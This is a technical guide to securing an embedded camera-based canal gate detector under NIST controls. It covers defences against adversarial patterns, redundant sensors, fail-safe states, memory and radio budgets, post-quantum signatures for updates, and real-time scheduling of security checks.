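The measure adds no memory use or running time on the device, because the extra work takes place on the training computers. A smoothing filter on the device, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, did about as well in the same test. It cut the attack's success rate to 62% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 percentage points. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the filter needs about 175,000 compare-and-swap steps for a 96 by 96 image, which should take a 200 MHz microcontroller a few milliseconds.

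### Input detectors

Input detectors examine each image for signs of an attack, and some also erase the suspicious area before the main model runs. The agency could use one to implement SI-10 and send its alerts to the monitoring tools required by SI-4(2). In its outline, NIST already interprets SI-4(2) as covering evasion attempts.

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences against printed patterns. Without any defence, average precision on people was 31% across the object detection models they attacked. These are three of the results:

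| Defence | Average precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61% | 44 ms |
| NutNet | 77% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76% | about 30 seconds |

NutNet's benefit is large, but it would use 71 of the 100 ms between the gate detector's images even if the device were as fast as the researchers' computers. A microcontroller is almost certainly much slower.

A detector can also be too big to store. Zimmer and colleagues built one that counts the separate shapes in a picture, because their infrared attack patterns add many edges to a plain sign. It missed 2% of attack images when the camera stood still and 25% when the camera was in a moving car. They set the thresholds with pictures from the same experiments, so it might do worse elsewhere. The detector relies on the large version of Segment Anything, which has about 300 million parameters. At one byte each, they would need about 75 times the gate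 detector's flash. Counting shapes also might not suit a canal, where reeds and ripples produce many of them.

Attackers who know about a defence can often design around it. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks easily got past SAC but had little effect on PAD. Most of the defences also did poorly against patterns that look like natural pictures. In the physical tests, PAD tended to mistake people for patterns. This fault is more worrying for this application because PAD could erase a swimmer from the gate detector's picture.

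Running the detector at headquarters, on the image from each gate closing, would avoid the limits on size and speed, but the detector could alert staff only after the event.

### A second kind of sensor

A light beam across the opening, or a sensor that measures the resistance against the gate, can detect a boat without the model. Paint that fools the camera's model would not fool either one. Adding such a sensor implements SI-22 (information diversity), which requires an organization to identify alternative sources of information for essential functions and use them when the main source fails or becomes corrupted.

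The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the device combines the readings. If the gate stops when either sensor reports an obstruction, an attacker has to defeat both to hide a boat. If the gate stops only when both report one, defeating a single sensor is enough. The first rule is safer for swimmers but produces more false stops. For example, two independent sensors that each give a false alarm 1% of the time would together cause false stops about 2% of the time.

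One extra reading takes the processor almost no time, so the expense comes mostly from buying, wiring, powering and maintaining the extra sensor. Xiao and colleagues rate redundant sensors high for cost, impact on use and maintenance. They give no success rate, so the agency would have to measure the benefit with real boats and test objects. They also note that interference through a cable can reach every sensor connected to it. The beam and the camera should therefore have separate, filtered power supplies where possible.

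### Voting over several images

The detector's camera takes ten images a second, so the device could require several detections before it stops the gate. This voting rule filters the model's results, so it can count towards SI-15 (information output filtering), which requires a system to check that a program's output matches what the organization expects.

Suppose the model reports an obstruction in 1% of images of empty water. If the device requires three consecutive detections, the third arrives 200 ms after the first, so the rule adds 200 ms. The probability of a false alarm in all three images is

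0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The table compares this rule with two others. It assumes that the model detects a real boat in 95% of images, that a closing takes 60 seconds, or 600 images, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping the gate | Minimum added delay | Chance of a false stop during one closing | Chance of detecting a boat within three images |
|---|---|---|---|
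| One detection | none | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Two of the last three images | 100 ms | about 11% | 99.3% |
| Three in a row | 200 ms | about 0.06% | 85.7% |

The first rule would make the gate almost unusable. The last rule nearly eliminates false stops, but it misses a boat in the first three images about one time in seven. Voting needs only a few bytes of memory and a few instructions. Its main drawback is the delay, which has to fit within the gate's deadlines.

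False alarms in consecutive images should not be treated as independent, because two images taken 100 ms apart show almost the same scene. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause another in the next. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, which is 8,100 times the estimate that assumes independence. The agency should measure how often three occur in a row on long recordings of the canal instead of calculating it from the rate for single images.

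A fixed pattern in the scene is the worst case because it can produce the same error in every image. In one of the videos that Zimmer and colleagues recorded from a moving car, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 162 of 163 frames. Voting would give almost no protection against such a pattern on a boat. If the model detected the boat in one image, a rule that required two or three detections would discard the correct result. The three-in-a-row rule makes hiding a boat easier, since the attacker needs the model to miss only one image in every three.

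Keeping detections in memory longer can help against attacks that work only some of the time. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed whenever the car could detect it, but a single success may be enough to fake one. The gate detector could stop the gate after two detections in three images and keep it stopped until it has recorded 20 clear images in a row. This would make a swimmer whom the model detects only briefly safer, but false stops would last at least two seconds longer.

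### Output limits

SI-15 can also limit the effect of a wrong result. The device could reject a score outside the model's normal range, or a result in which a boat disappears from the middle of the opening from one image to the next. It could also let the model stop the gate but never start it, so that every movement requires a separate command from staff or a water-level controller.

These limits need only a few comparisons per image. Their success rate depends on which wrong outputs the agency rules out. They fail when the wrong output looks normal. For example, "no obstruction" is the model's most common result, so the device would not reject it when a painted boat arrives.

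### A safe fallback state

When a check does detect a problem, the device needs a safe response. CP-12 is already in the agency's starting set and provides a restricted mode. SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) adds a list of failures with a procedure for each, and SC-24 (fail in known state) requires the organization to choose the state in which the system fails and the information it preserves. The entries for the canal might look like this:

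| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The picture is white, black or frozen | Stop the gate, alert headquarters and allow only manual control |
| The light beam reports an object and the camera does not | Stop the gate and save the image |
| The model gives no result in time | Stop the gate and restart the model |

Stopping the gate protects a swimmer but may be dangerous in a flood. The agency therefore has to decide who may override the stop and find out how quickly a technician can reach the gate if the radio link is down. For SC-24, it could define the known state as motor off, gate held in position and the last image saved in flash memory.

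The fallback takes little processing, though it may need a relay that cuts the motor's power independently of the processor. It activates only when a check detects a problem, so if a detector misses 25% of attack images, the fallback will not respond to those images. An attacker could also trigger it on purpose by blinding the camera with a cheap laser, forcing the gate into manual control during a flood. The agency should include that case in its emergency plans.

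### Which controls the agency has to add

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Use at the canal |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10 | Yes | Reject blank, dazzled or frozen images |
| SI-4(2) | Yes | Report suspected attacks |
| SI-15 | No | Voting and limits on the model's results |
| SI-17 | No | A procedure for each kind of failure |
| SC-24 | No, high only | A defined state for the gate after a failure |
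| SI-22 | No | A second kind of sensor |
| SA-15(1) | No | A minimum detection rate on attacked images |

The agency should add SI-15, SI-17, SC-24 and SI-22 to the detector's plan, after checking whether the OT overlay has already added any of them. SA-15(1) belongs in the training system's plan. NIST's AI outline lists SI-15 and SI-17 as candidates but not SC-24 or SI-22, so an agency that used only the outline would miss the second sensor. If the budget allows only one new piece of hardware, it should be the second sensor, because no other measure here can stop the gate for a painted boat when the model reports clear water in every image.

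## Fitting controls into limited memory, processing power and bandwidth

The canal agency now has more technical controls than the baseline included, and they all share the same 4 MB of flash, 1 MB of RAM, single core, battery and radio link. An engineer who judges each control separately may approve several that fit individually but not together. A resource budget lists them all in one table before anyone writes code.

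### A resource budget

For each technical control, the engineers record five costs:

- **Flash:** the code, keys and stored data.
- **RAM:** the peak, and what else is running at that moment. A check that runs before the model starts can borrow the model's memory.
- **Processor time:** the time per use and the number of uses a day. Estimates for cryptography often start from cycles per byte, which *Systematic Review of Lightweight Cryptographic Algorithms* (2026) defines as the clock cycles needed to process each byte of data. Multiplying by the number of bytes and dividing by the clock speed gives the time.
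- **Energy:** power multiplied by time, for the processor and the radio.
- **Bytes sent:** the message itself plus its headers, authentication codes and retries.

They then decide where the control should go. The first choice is the device itself, perhaps with a different algorithm or parameter value. If that fails, a gateway, which is a larger computer that connects small devices to the rest of the network, may be able to do the work. If moving the work would lose the protection, the agency needs a compensating control, and the authorizing official must decide whether to accept any remaining risk.

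If the gate detector has a 200 MHz clock, and its processor draws 80 mW and its radio 100 mW, sending one byte at 1 kbit/s takes 8 ms and uses 0.8 mJ. The processor could run for 10 ms, or two million clock cycles, on the same energy. Computing more in order to send less therefore nearly always saves energy.

A processor's power consumption varies with the chip and its mode. *CryptoSRAM* (2025) lists a microcontroller that draws 11.21 mA at 110 MHz and 0.23 mA in sleep mode, both at 1.8 volts, or about 20 mW and 0.4 mW respectively. An engineer therefore needs to know how long a control keeps the chip awake.

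Here is the budget for the detector, with rough assumptions for the small entries:

| Control | Flash | RAM | Processor time | Radio | Radio energy | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates and boot checks (SI-7, CM-14) | 52 KB | Borrowed before the model starts | A few seconds per start | 12.5 KB per update | 10 J per update | Device |
| Encrypted link (SC-8(1)) | A few KB | 1 KB | Under 1 ms per message | 4 KB a day | 3 J a day | Device |
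| Encrypted storage (SC-28(1)) | A few KB | None extra | None with a hardware engine | None | None | Device hardware |
| Event log (AU-2, AU-4) | 380 KB | 4 KB | Very little | 12.8 KB a day | 10 J a day | Device, with copies at headquarters |
| Long-term retention (AU-11) | None | None | None | None extra | None extra | Headquarters |
| Malware scanning (SI-3) | Hundreds of MB | Hundreds of MB | Repeated scans | 100 KB a day | 82 J a day | Office, with a compensating control on the device |
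| Software allowlisting (CM-7(5)) | Under 1 KB | None extra | Part of the boot check | Part of each update | Part of each update | Device |

### Dividing the flash

The detector has two storage slots for its firmware and two for its model. It writes an update into the spare slot and switches over only after checking the update, so a power failure halfway through leaves a working version. Removing the spare slots would free 1,800 KB, but one failed update could then disable the gate until a technician arrived.

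| Use | Size |
|---|---|
| Boot loader, the first program to run | 64 KB |
| Two firmware slots of 700 KB | 1,400 KB |
| Two model slots of 1,100 KB | 2,200 KB |
| Everything else | 432 KB |
| **Total** | **4,096 KB** |

The remaining 432 KB has to hold the log and several smaller items. The model fills its slot, so its signature has to go elsewhere. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The agency could put the signatures in two manifests, one for the current release and one for the previous. Each manifest lists a 32-byte hash of the firmware and another of the model, and the agency signs the list once. Signing the hashes together also prevents an attacker from pairing new firmware with an old model that has a known weakness.

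Two manifests of 16 KB each, two copies of the settings at 4 KB each and 12 KB for the last camera image take up 52 KB. That leaves 380 KB for the log.

### Audit logs

An engineer's first thought might be to log every result from the model. At ten results a second and 64 bytes per record, the log grows by 640 bytes a second. Even if it had the whole 432 KB, it would be full in

442,368 ÷ 640 = 691 seconds, or about 11.5 minutes.

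The device would overwrite the record of an attack within a quarter of an hour. The radio could not send the log off the device fast enough to save it, because logging produces 640 bytes (5,120 bits) a second, five times what the link can carry. If each flash block survives 100,000 erasures, a common rating, overwriting the log 125 times a day would also wear out the flash in about 800 days.

Logging only events, at 200 records a day, adds 12,800 bytes a day to the log, which would fill 432 KB in about 34 days. Only 380 KB is available, and one 4 KB block of that is kept free for erasing, so the space lasts 30 days.

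The device can still keep a useful account of the model's behaviour. It could save an hourly count of images, detections and unusual scores, which reduces 864,000 results a day to 24 records. It could also hold the last 30 seconds of results in RAM at four bytes each and save them only when the gate stops. Those 300 results take 1,200 bytes, or 19 log records.

These calculations fill in the blanks in the audit controls:

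| Control | What the agency has to specify | Value for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Events to log | Starts, boot checks, updates, logins, cabinet openings, changed settings, gate movements, stops and faults, plus an hourly summary of the model's results |
| AU-4 | Retention the storage must accommodate | 30 days at 200 records a day |
| AU-4(1) | How often to transfer the log | Daily, and immediately for security events |
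| AU-5 | Response to a logging failure | Alert headquarters within an hour and overwrite the oldest transferred records first |
| AU-11 | How long to keep records | The period in the agency's records policy, met at headquarters |

A day's records take 102 seconds to send, about 0.1% of the link's time. If the radio fails, a technician has 30 days to collect the log before the device overwrites records that exist nowhere else.

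An attacker at the cabinet could try to shorten that period by creating events on purpose. The login limit allows five wrong codes a minute, so if the device wrote a record for each one, the attacker could overwrite the whole 6,000-record log in 20 hours. The device should therefore write one record for every five wrong codes, which extends this to 100 hours, and send the first record immediately. A security record takes half a second to send, so headquarters would probably have it before the attacker could overwrite anything.

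### Measured costs of cryptography

Most of the other controls in the budget depend on cryptography. Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, timed signatures on a cheap microcontroller with 264 KB of RAM. They compared ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method, with ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard for resisting quantum computers. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives figures for a faster chip and for SLH-DSA, a standard built only from hash functions. The last column applies their results to the canal's radio link:

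| Method | Processor | Signing | Checking | Stack memory for signing | Signature | Time on the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz | 93 ms | 321 ms | not given | 64 bytes | 0.5 s |
| ML-DSA-44 | Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz | 159 ms | 44 ms | 50.6 KB | 2,420 bytes | 19 s |
| ML-DSA-65 | Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz | 257 ms | 72 ms | 77.6 KB | 3,309 bytes | 26 s |
| ML-DSA-65, low-memory version | Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | 145 ms | not given | 6.5 KB | 3,309 bytes | 26 s |
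| SLH-DSA-128s | Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | 45.6 s | not given | 2.5 KB | 7,856 bytes | 63 s |
| SLH-DSA-128f | Cortex-M4, 168 MHz | 2.2 s | not given | not given | 17,088 bytes | 137 s |

The detector mostly needs to check signatures, since the agency signs updates at its office. ML-DSA checked signatures faster than ECDSA on the same chip, but Chhetri and colleagues took the two from different software libraries, so part of the gap may come from the code. SLH-DSA signs slowly, but that matters little if an office computer does the signing a few times a year.

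ML-DSA signing time is also unpredictable, because the algorithm keeps generating candidate signatures until one passes its tests. Across 10,000 ML-DSA-44 signatures, half took less than 144 ms, one in a hundred took at least 584 ms and the slowest took 1,157 ms. Verifying a signature took almost exactly the same time on every run.

A signature algorithm that fits in a chip's memory on its own may not fit alongside the device's other software. ML-DSA-65 signing needs about 87 KB, including the keys and signature, which should fit easily in 264 KB. But in *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026) ran out of memory on the same chip when they used ML-DSA-65 to open a secure connection over WiFi. They did not record how much memory was free, but the network software must have used much of the 264 KB. The detector could run out of memory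 in the same way. If the model, images and firmware used 900 KB of its 1,024 KB, ML-DSA-65 signing would fit in the remaining 124 KB, but ML-DSA-87 signing, which needs about 132 KB, would not.

Gillot and colleagues also measured energy with a power meter, whereas Chhetri and colleagues estimated it from a data sheet. A connection with ML-DSA-44 and ML-KEM-512, a matching standard for agreeing on keys, took 197 ms and about 7 mJ above the idle level, compared with 758 ms and about 20 mJ for an elliptic-curve connection. On another chip, one popular elliptic-curve method ran far more slowly because the library had no optimized code for that processor. Chhetri and colleagues also found that compiling for small size instead of speed made most operations 4% to 16% slower. The agency should therefore measure its own build on its own chip, particularly because FIPS 140 requires a validated module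 and these teams tested other code.

### Ascon and other symmetric methods

NIST SP 800-232 standardizes Ascon, a family of symmetric (shared-key) methods for small devices. Its encryption method, Ascon-AEAD128, encrypts a message and produces a 16-byte code for detecting any change to it. The algorithm works on a 40-byte state, so it needs very little RAM.

Ascon encryption is very fast in hardware. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) compares seven hardware engines for Ascon-128a, a close predecessor of the standard. The chosen engine protects a four-byte sensor reading in 15 clock cycles at 100 MHz. It uses 1,677 lookup tables, the small logic units of a programmable chip. A design that did everything in one step needed 15,603 lookup tables and was too slow for the processor's clock.

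Those figures do not apply to software on a microcontroller. As a cautious estimate, suppose the detector's software needs 200 cycles per byte. Encrypting a 64-byte record would then take 64 microseconds plus a little setup, while sending it takes 512 milliseconds. Even if encryption took ten times as long, the radio would remain the bottleneck. The agency can therefore choose between Ascon and AES, the usual alternative, mainly by which one it can buy in a validated module.

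### Messages and updates over a slow link

The radio is too slow for ML-DSA signatures to be practical on ordinary messages. A 64-byte alarm takes half a second to send. Adding a 16-byte authentication code and a four-byte counter raises that to 0.7 seconds, while adding an ML-DSA-65 signature instead raises it to 27 seconds. If a gate takes 60 seconds to close, it would be nearly half closed before headquarters received the whole signed alarm.

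A large signature is also less likely to arrive complete. Çakal and Özdemir (2026), in *Securing Edge & Physical AI*, warn that signatures of this size break into many packets on slow links. An ML-DSA-65 signature needs 17 packets if each holds 200 bytes. If each packet had a 5% chance of being lost, all 17 would arrive on the first attempt only 42% of the time.

The agency should protect messages under SC-8(1) with a different symmetric key for each detector, installed before deployment to avoid a key exchange over the radio. An exchange using ML-KEM-512 would require sending 1,568 bytes, which would take about 12.5 seconds, before any useful data could be sent. A message counter stops an attacker from recording a command and replaying it. The counter must never repeat under the same key, even after a power cut, so the device should save it regularly and, when it restarts, skip past any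 values it might have used since the last save.

SC-8(1) lets an agency choose whether its cryptography prevents disclosure, detects changes or does both. A model update broadcast in readable form would give a copy of the model to anyone with a receiver, who would otherwise have to open a cabinet to get one. Encryption is therefore useful for this device even though anyone can see the canal. Ascon-AEAD128 provides both kinds of protection with the same 16 bytes, so the agency has little reason to leave out encryption.

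Updates also need a signature. To check a symmetric code, the detector must hold the same key that produces it, and a thief who extracted that key could create updates the detector would accept. A public key lets the detector check a signature but not make one. The cost is small here, because an update is already so large:

| Item | Size | Time at 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,309 bytes | 26 seconds |
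| Firmware | 700 KB | 1.6 hours |
| Model | 1,100 KB | 2.5 hours |

The signature adds 0.3% to the size of a model update. A larger problem is that an alarm may have to wait for the update to finish sending. If the sender splits the update into 128-byte blocks and gives alarms priority between blocks, an alarm waits at most about one second. If updates are limited to a quarter of the link's time, sending the model takes ten hours.

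The radio would use about 900 J to receive a model, so the agency might put off a routine update during several dark days. It could also retrain and send only the model's last layer. If that layer were 20 KB, the transfer would take under three minutes. The detector would then build the new model in its spare slot and check the complete model's signature. For an urgent fix to the whole model, a technician with a cable may be quicker.

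A larger network makes this worse. If 100 gates shared one radio channel, sending the model to each in turn would take over ten days. One broadcast would take 2.5 hours, but all 100 detectors would need the same decryption key, and a thief could get it from any of them. The signature would still stop the thief from sending a false update.

Putting an ML-DSA-65 signature on each of the 200 daily log records would occupy the radio for 88 minutes a day. *AMORT-V1* (2026) describes a method for industrial controllers in which each signed checkpoint covers many records and links to the previous checkpoint. At the canal, one checkpoint a day would take 26 seconds of radio time, but an attacker could still change the records made since the last checkpoint. The agency probably does not need these signatures, because the symmetric code already shows headquarters which detector sent a record. They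 would be useful if an outsider, such as a court, had to verify the log without holding the secret key.

### Devices with long service lives

The boot loader causes the most concern over a 15-year service life, because the agency may be unable to replace it remotely without the risk of disabling the device. A large enough quantum computer would break ECDSA, so a boot loader that accepts only ECDSA is a poor choice for a new device. ML-DSA is the obvious replacement, but recent results have weakened the case for relying on it alone.

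The security of ML-DSA and ML-KEM depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If the standards were scaled up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

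The attack is no threat at the sizes in use today. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of independent cryptographers, concludes that it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether this will make the actual standards easier to break. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

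NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will also publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods but has given no new dates. Any date before the current 2035 limit would further shorten the useful life of an ECDSA-only device.

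The federal deadlines for post-quantum migration have not changed. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives them as the end of 2031 for signatures on high-value assets and high-impact systems, and 2035 for the rest. The moderate-impact detector has the 2035 deadline unless the agency designates it a high-value asset. If somebody found the gate's clutch rusted solid and the detector's rating rose to high, the agency could have up to four fewer years to migrate.

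CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations and making them easy to replace. The detector can follow this advice for updates at little cost:

- **A higher level of ML-DSA.** ML-DSA-87 has a 4,627-byte signature, which adds about 11 seconds to an update. Chhetri and colleagues measured 120 ms to check one, compared with 72 ms for ML-DSA-65.
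- **A second signature.** The lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes. If the boot loader required a valid ML-DSA-87 signature and a valid SLH-DSA-128s signature, an attacker would have to break both. Together they take up 12,483 bytes and 100 seconds of radio time, about 1% of a model update.
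- **Spare room.** Both signatures fit in a 16 KB manifest. The code for checking them should take about 20 KB of the 64 KB boot loader, which leaves space for another method.

The second signature adds code to validate and a private key to guard. An agency that wants only one method in a boot loader it cannot replace should prefer a hash-based one. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SLH-DSA for rare, high-value signatures, though it rejects the method for frequent transactions. ML-DSA alone is still reasonable where technicians can easily replace the boot loader.

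LMS is another hash-based option, with smaller signatures than SLH-DSA. Its signer must never use the same one-time key twice, which is hard to guarantee on a device that may lose power or restore an old backup. An office that signs a few updates a year can manage this more easily. An LMS key with a tree of height 10 can sign 1,024 times, enough for one update a week for more than 19 years.

MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports similar advice from the National Security Agency, which wants owners of national security systems to give priority to firmware signatures and to buy equipment with spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. The civilian canal agency does not have to follow this advice, but buying spare flash with the detectors is much cheaper than replacing every detector later.

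None of this affects the detector's radio messages, because Ascon and AES do not depend on lattices.

### Encrypted storage

SC-28(1) requires cryptographic protection for stored information that the agency specifies. Encrypting the radio keys, settings and log is easy, since the log grows by only 12,800 bytes a day. The model is much harder, because the detector reads all 1,100 KB of it ten times a second. The processor would have to decrypt

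1,126,400 × 10 = 11.3 million bytes a second.

A 200 MHz core has fewer than 18 cycles for each of those bytes, even if it does nothing else. At the assumed 200 cycles per byte, software decryption would need more than 11 such cores. A separate security chip would not solve this, because these chips usually communicate over a slow connection meant for keys and short messages.

The practical solution is a microcontroller that decrypts flash in hardware as the processor reads it. The agency should require this feature when it buys the device, because software cannot add it later. It should also check that the decryption hardware's validation certificate covers this use.

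If the agency already owns detectors without such an engine, it could leave the model off the list of information that SC-28(1) protects. The plan should then record the risk of model theft for the authorizing official and add tamper detection under SR-9. Encrypting only the spare copy of the model would give almost no protection, since a thief could read the active one.

### Allowlisting in place of scanning

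A malware scanner compares files with a large database of known malicious code. Desktop scanners' databases take up hundreds of megabytes, but the detector has 4 MB. A daily update of 100 KB would take nearly 14 minutes of radio time. The scanner would also have little to find, because most known malware targets desktop and server operating systems that the detector does not run.

Allowlisting under CM-7(5) instead requires an agency to list the software that may run and block everything else. This is difficult on an office computer with hundreds of programs but easy on the detector, which has one firmware image and one model. The list is the two 32-byte hashes in the manifest, and the boot loader does not start anything that doesn't match.

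CM-7(5) is already in the moderate baseline, so CM-14 remains the replacement for SI-3 on the device. SI-3 still applies at the office, where ordinary scanners can check update files and the computers that build them.

An allowlist does not show whether the listed software is safe. If an attacker alters the source code before the agency signs the software, the detector will run the altered version. Securing the build computers is therefore more important than it would be for a device that could run a scanner.

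### What to move to a gateway

In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) suggest light protections on small sensors and heavier ones on a capable gateway. If the canal agency installed a mains-powered Linux gateway at the far end of the radio link, the gateway could keep copies of the log, filter commands, scan updates and hold lists of revoked keys.

The gateway works best on data that passes through it anyway. It cannot reduce traffic on the slow link, because the detector still has to send any data the gateway examines. For example, the gateway could not inspect every camera image, since each takes about 74 seconds to arrive.

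A second computer inside the cabinet would have a fast cable connection to the detector, but even a small Linux board drawing 3 watts would use 72 Wh a day, compared with about 2 Wh for the detector's processor. It would also be exposed to the same attacker.

Encryption has to start on the detector. If the canal gateway did all the encryption, anyone near the water could read and alter the radio traffic before it reached the gateway. Gillot and colleagues make the same point about servers at the edge of a cloud network, where data first encrypted at the server is exposed on its way there.

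Some attacks remain possible even with an encrypted radio link and an honest gateway:

| Task | What the gateway can do | What an attacker at the cabinet can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Reject files with bad signatures | Write a false model straight into flash |
| Logs | Keep records that nobody at the cabinet can erase | Delete or invent records before the detector sends them |
| Commands | Block staff who lack permission | Connect directly to the motor's wires |
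| Sensor data | Check that messages carry the right code | Cover the lens or stage a scene |
| Loss of contact | Raise an alarm when messages stop | Send normal-looking messages with a stolen key |

The agency should use the gateway to check that the detector is still transmitting. A 32-byte status message every ten minutes takes up about 37 seconds of radio time a day, and two missed messages in a row could prompt a visit. This would catch someone who cut the antenna cable before opening the cabinet, but not someone who had extracted the radio key, because the gateway cannot distinguish that person's messages from the detector's.

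The detector has to keep its boot check even if the gateway has already checked the same update, because the gateway checks only files that arrive through the network. An attacker with a programming cable can load a file directly onto the detector.

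## Fitting controls around real-time deadlines

The gate detector's resource budget records how much processor time each control uses, but not when the control runs. A 30 ms check that runs twice a second uses little processor time, but if it delays a command to stop the gate, it can cause the accident the agency wanted to prevent.

### Tasks, priorities and blocking

Suppose the detector runs three main tasks. Each must finish before its next run is due, so its deadline equals its period.

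| Task | Worst-case execution time | Period and deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate control | 2 ms | 10 ms | High |
| Inference (running the model on one image) | 40 ms | 100 ms | Middle |
| Model integrity check | 30 ms | 500 ms | Low |

The worst-case execution time is the longest a task can take without interruptions. Engineers often estimate it by timing the task many times. NC State University's *Analyzing Responsiveness* (2025), a set of course slides, classes this method as unsafe because the slowest observed run may be faster than the slowest possible run. The agency could time inference on a million images and never see the combination of slow flash reads that makes inference take 43 ms. Analysing the program and the chip gives a safe limit, though it is often pessimistic.

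The detector has one core, so a scheduler runs whichever ready task has the highest priority. A common rule, described in TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2025), gives tasks with shorter periods higher priority. If gate control becomes ready during inference, the scheduler preempts the model, pausing it to run gate control and then resuming it.

Blocking is the opposite case, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one because the less urgent task has turned off interruptions or is using something both need. Suppose gate control has to write to the log while the integrity check is in the middle of a 1 ms log entry. Gate control has to wait for the check to finish the entry. Inference has priority over the check and could pause it for 40 ms, so gate control would have to wait for inference too. *Blocking time under basic priority inheritance* (2018) credits Sha, Rajkumar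 and Lehoczky with two solutions. In the simpler one, priority inheritance, the check runs at gate control's priority until it releases the log, so inference cannot interrupt it.

### Calculating response times

A task's response time runs from the moment it becomes ready to the moment it finishes. With fixed priorities, the longest possible response time is

R_i = C_i + B_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ × C_j

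- **R_i** is the worst-case response time of task i.
- **C_i** is its worst-case execution time.
- **B_i** is the longest time that lower-priority tasks can block it.
- **Σ** adds up the last term for every task j with a higher priority than task i.
- **T_j** and **C_j** are the period and worst-case execution time of task j.
- **⌈ ⌉** means rounding up to a whole number.

The rounded fraction is the number of times task j can become ready before task i finishes. The worst case occurs when task i and all higher-priority tasks become ready at the same moment, a result that *A Note on Modeling Self-Suspending Time as Blocking Time in Real-Time Systems* (2016) attributes to Liu and Layland. This result applies if the calculated response time is no longer than task i's period.

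R_i appears on both sides, so engineers solve the equation by repeated substitution. For inference without blocking, they start with 40 ms. Gate control can become ready four times in 40 ms, which adds 8 ms and gives 48 ms. It can become ready five times in 48 ms, which adds 10 ms to the original 40 ms and gives 50 ms. The count for 50 ms is also five, so R_i is 50 ms.

The integrity check could run in three ways:

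| Task | Deadline | Fully preemptible | Check cannot be interrupted | Check runs in 5 ms pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate control | 10 ms | 2 ms | **32 ms** | 7 ms |
| Inference | 100 ms | 50 ms | 88 ms | 57 ms |
| Integrity check | 500 ms | 88 ms | 82 ms | 88 ms |

If nothing can interrupt the check, gate control may wait 30 ms to start and can miss three deadlines in a row. Inference still meets its deadline, so testing only the model's speed would not reveal the problem. Total processor load would not reveal it either, because it is 66% in all three columns.

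Gate control has 8 ms to spare, so any uninterruptible piece of up to 8 ms would fit, and pieces of 5 ms leave some margin. This arrangement is known as deferred preemption. Bril, Lukkien and Verhaegh (2009) analyse it in *Worst-case response time analysis of real-time tasks under fixed-priority scheduling* and note that it also reduces the overhead of arbitrary interruptions.

The agency can now check whether voting over several images is fast enough. If an obstruction appears just after the camera takes an image, the next image may not come for 100 ms. Inference takes up to 57 ms, gate control starts its next run within 10 ms, and that run finishes within 7 ms. The worst-case total is 174 ms, or 274 ms if the device needs a second detection from the next image. A gate moving at 5 cm a second travels about 1.4 cm in 274 ms.

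### Research on scheduling security tasks

*Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems* (2016) describes a security task by its execution time, its desired period, a weight for its importance and a maximum period beyond which the check may no longer be effective. At the earlier estimate of 200 cycles per byte, the canal's processor can hash about 30,000 bytes in 30 ms, so a complete pass over the model takes 38 runs, or 19 seconds. If the agency wants to detect a false model within one 60-second closing, the maximum period is about 1.5 seconds. The manifest would also need a separate hash for each part of the model, about 1.2 KB in total.

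The simplest approach gives security tasks the lowest priority, so they run only when the processor is otherwise idle. Even then, running every check as often as its designer would like can overload the processor. The gate detector's check, for example, may need 88 ms to finish, so it could not reliably run every 50 ms. *A Design-Space Exploration for Allocating Security Tasks in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2017) gives security tasks the lowest priority and searches for periods as close as possible to the desired ones.

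A low-priority check is slow to respond when something looks wrong. *Contego* (2017) adds an active mode, in which security tasks can run ahead of some real-time tasks. At the canal, opening the cabinet could start this mode. The check would then run every 100 ms, with priority over inference but not over gate control, and a full pass over the model would take 3.8 seconds instead of 19. Inference would take up to 88 ms and still meet its deadline. The load would rise to 90%, however, so the mode should end after a set time to save the battery.

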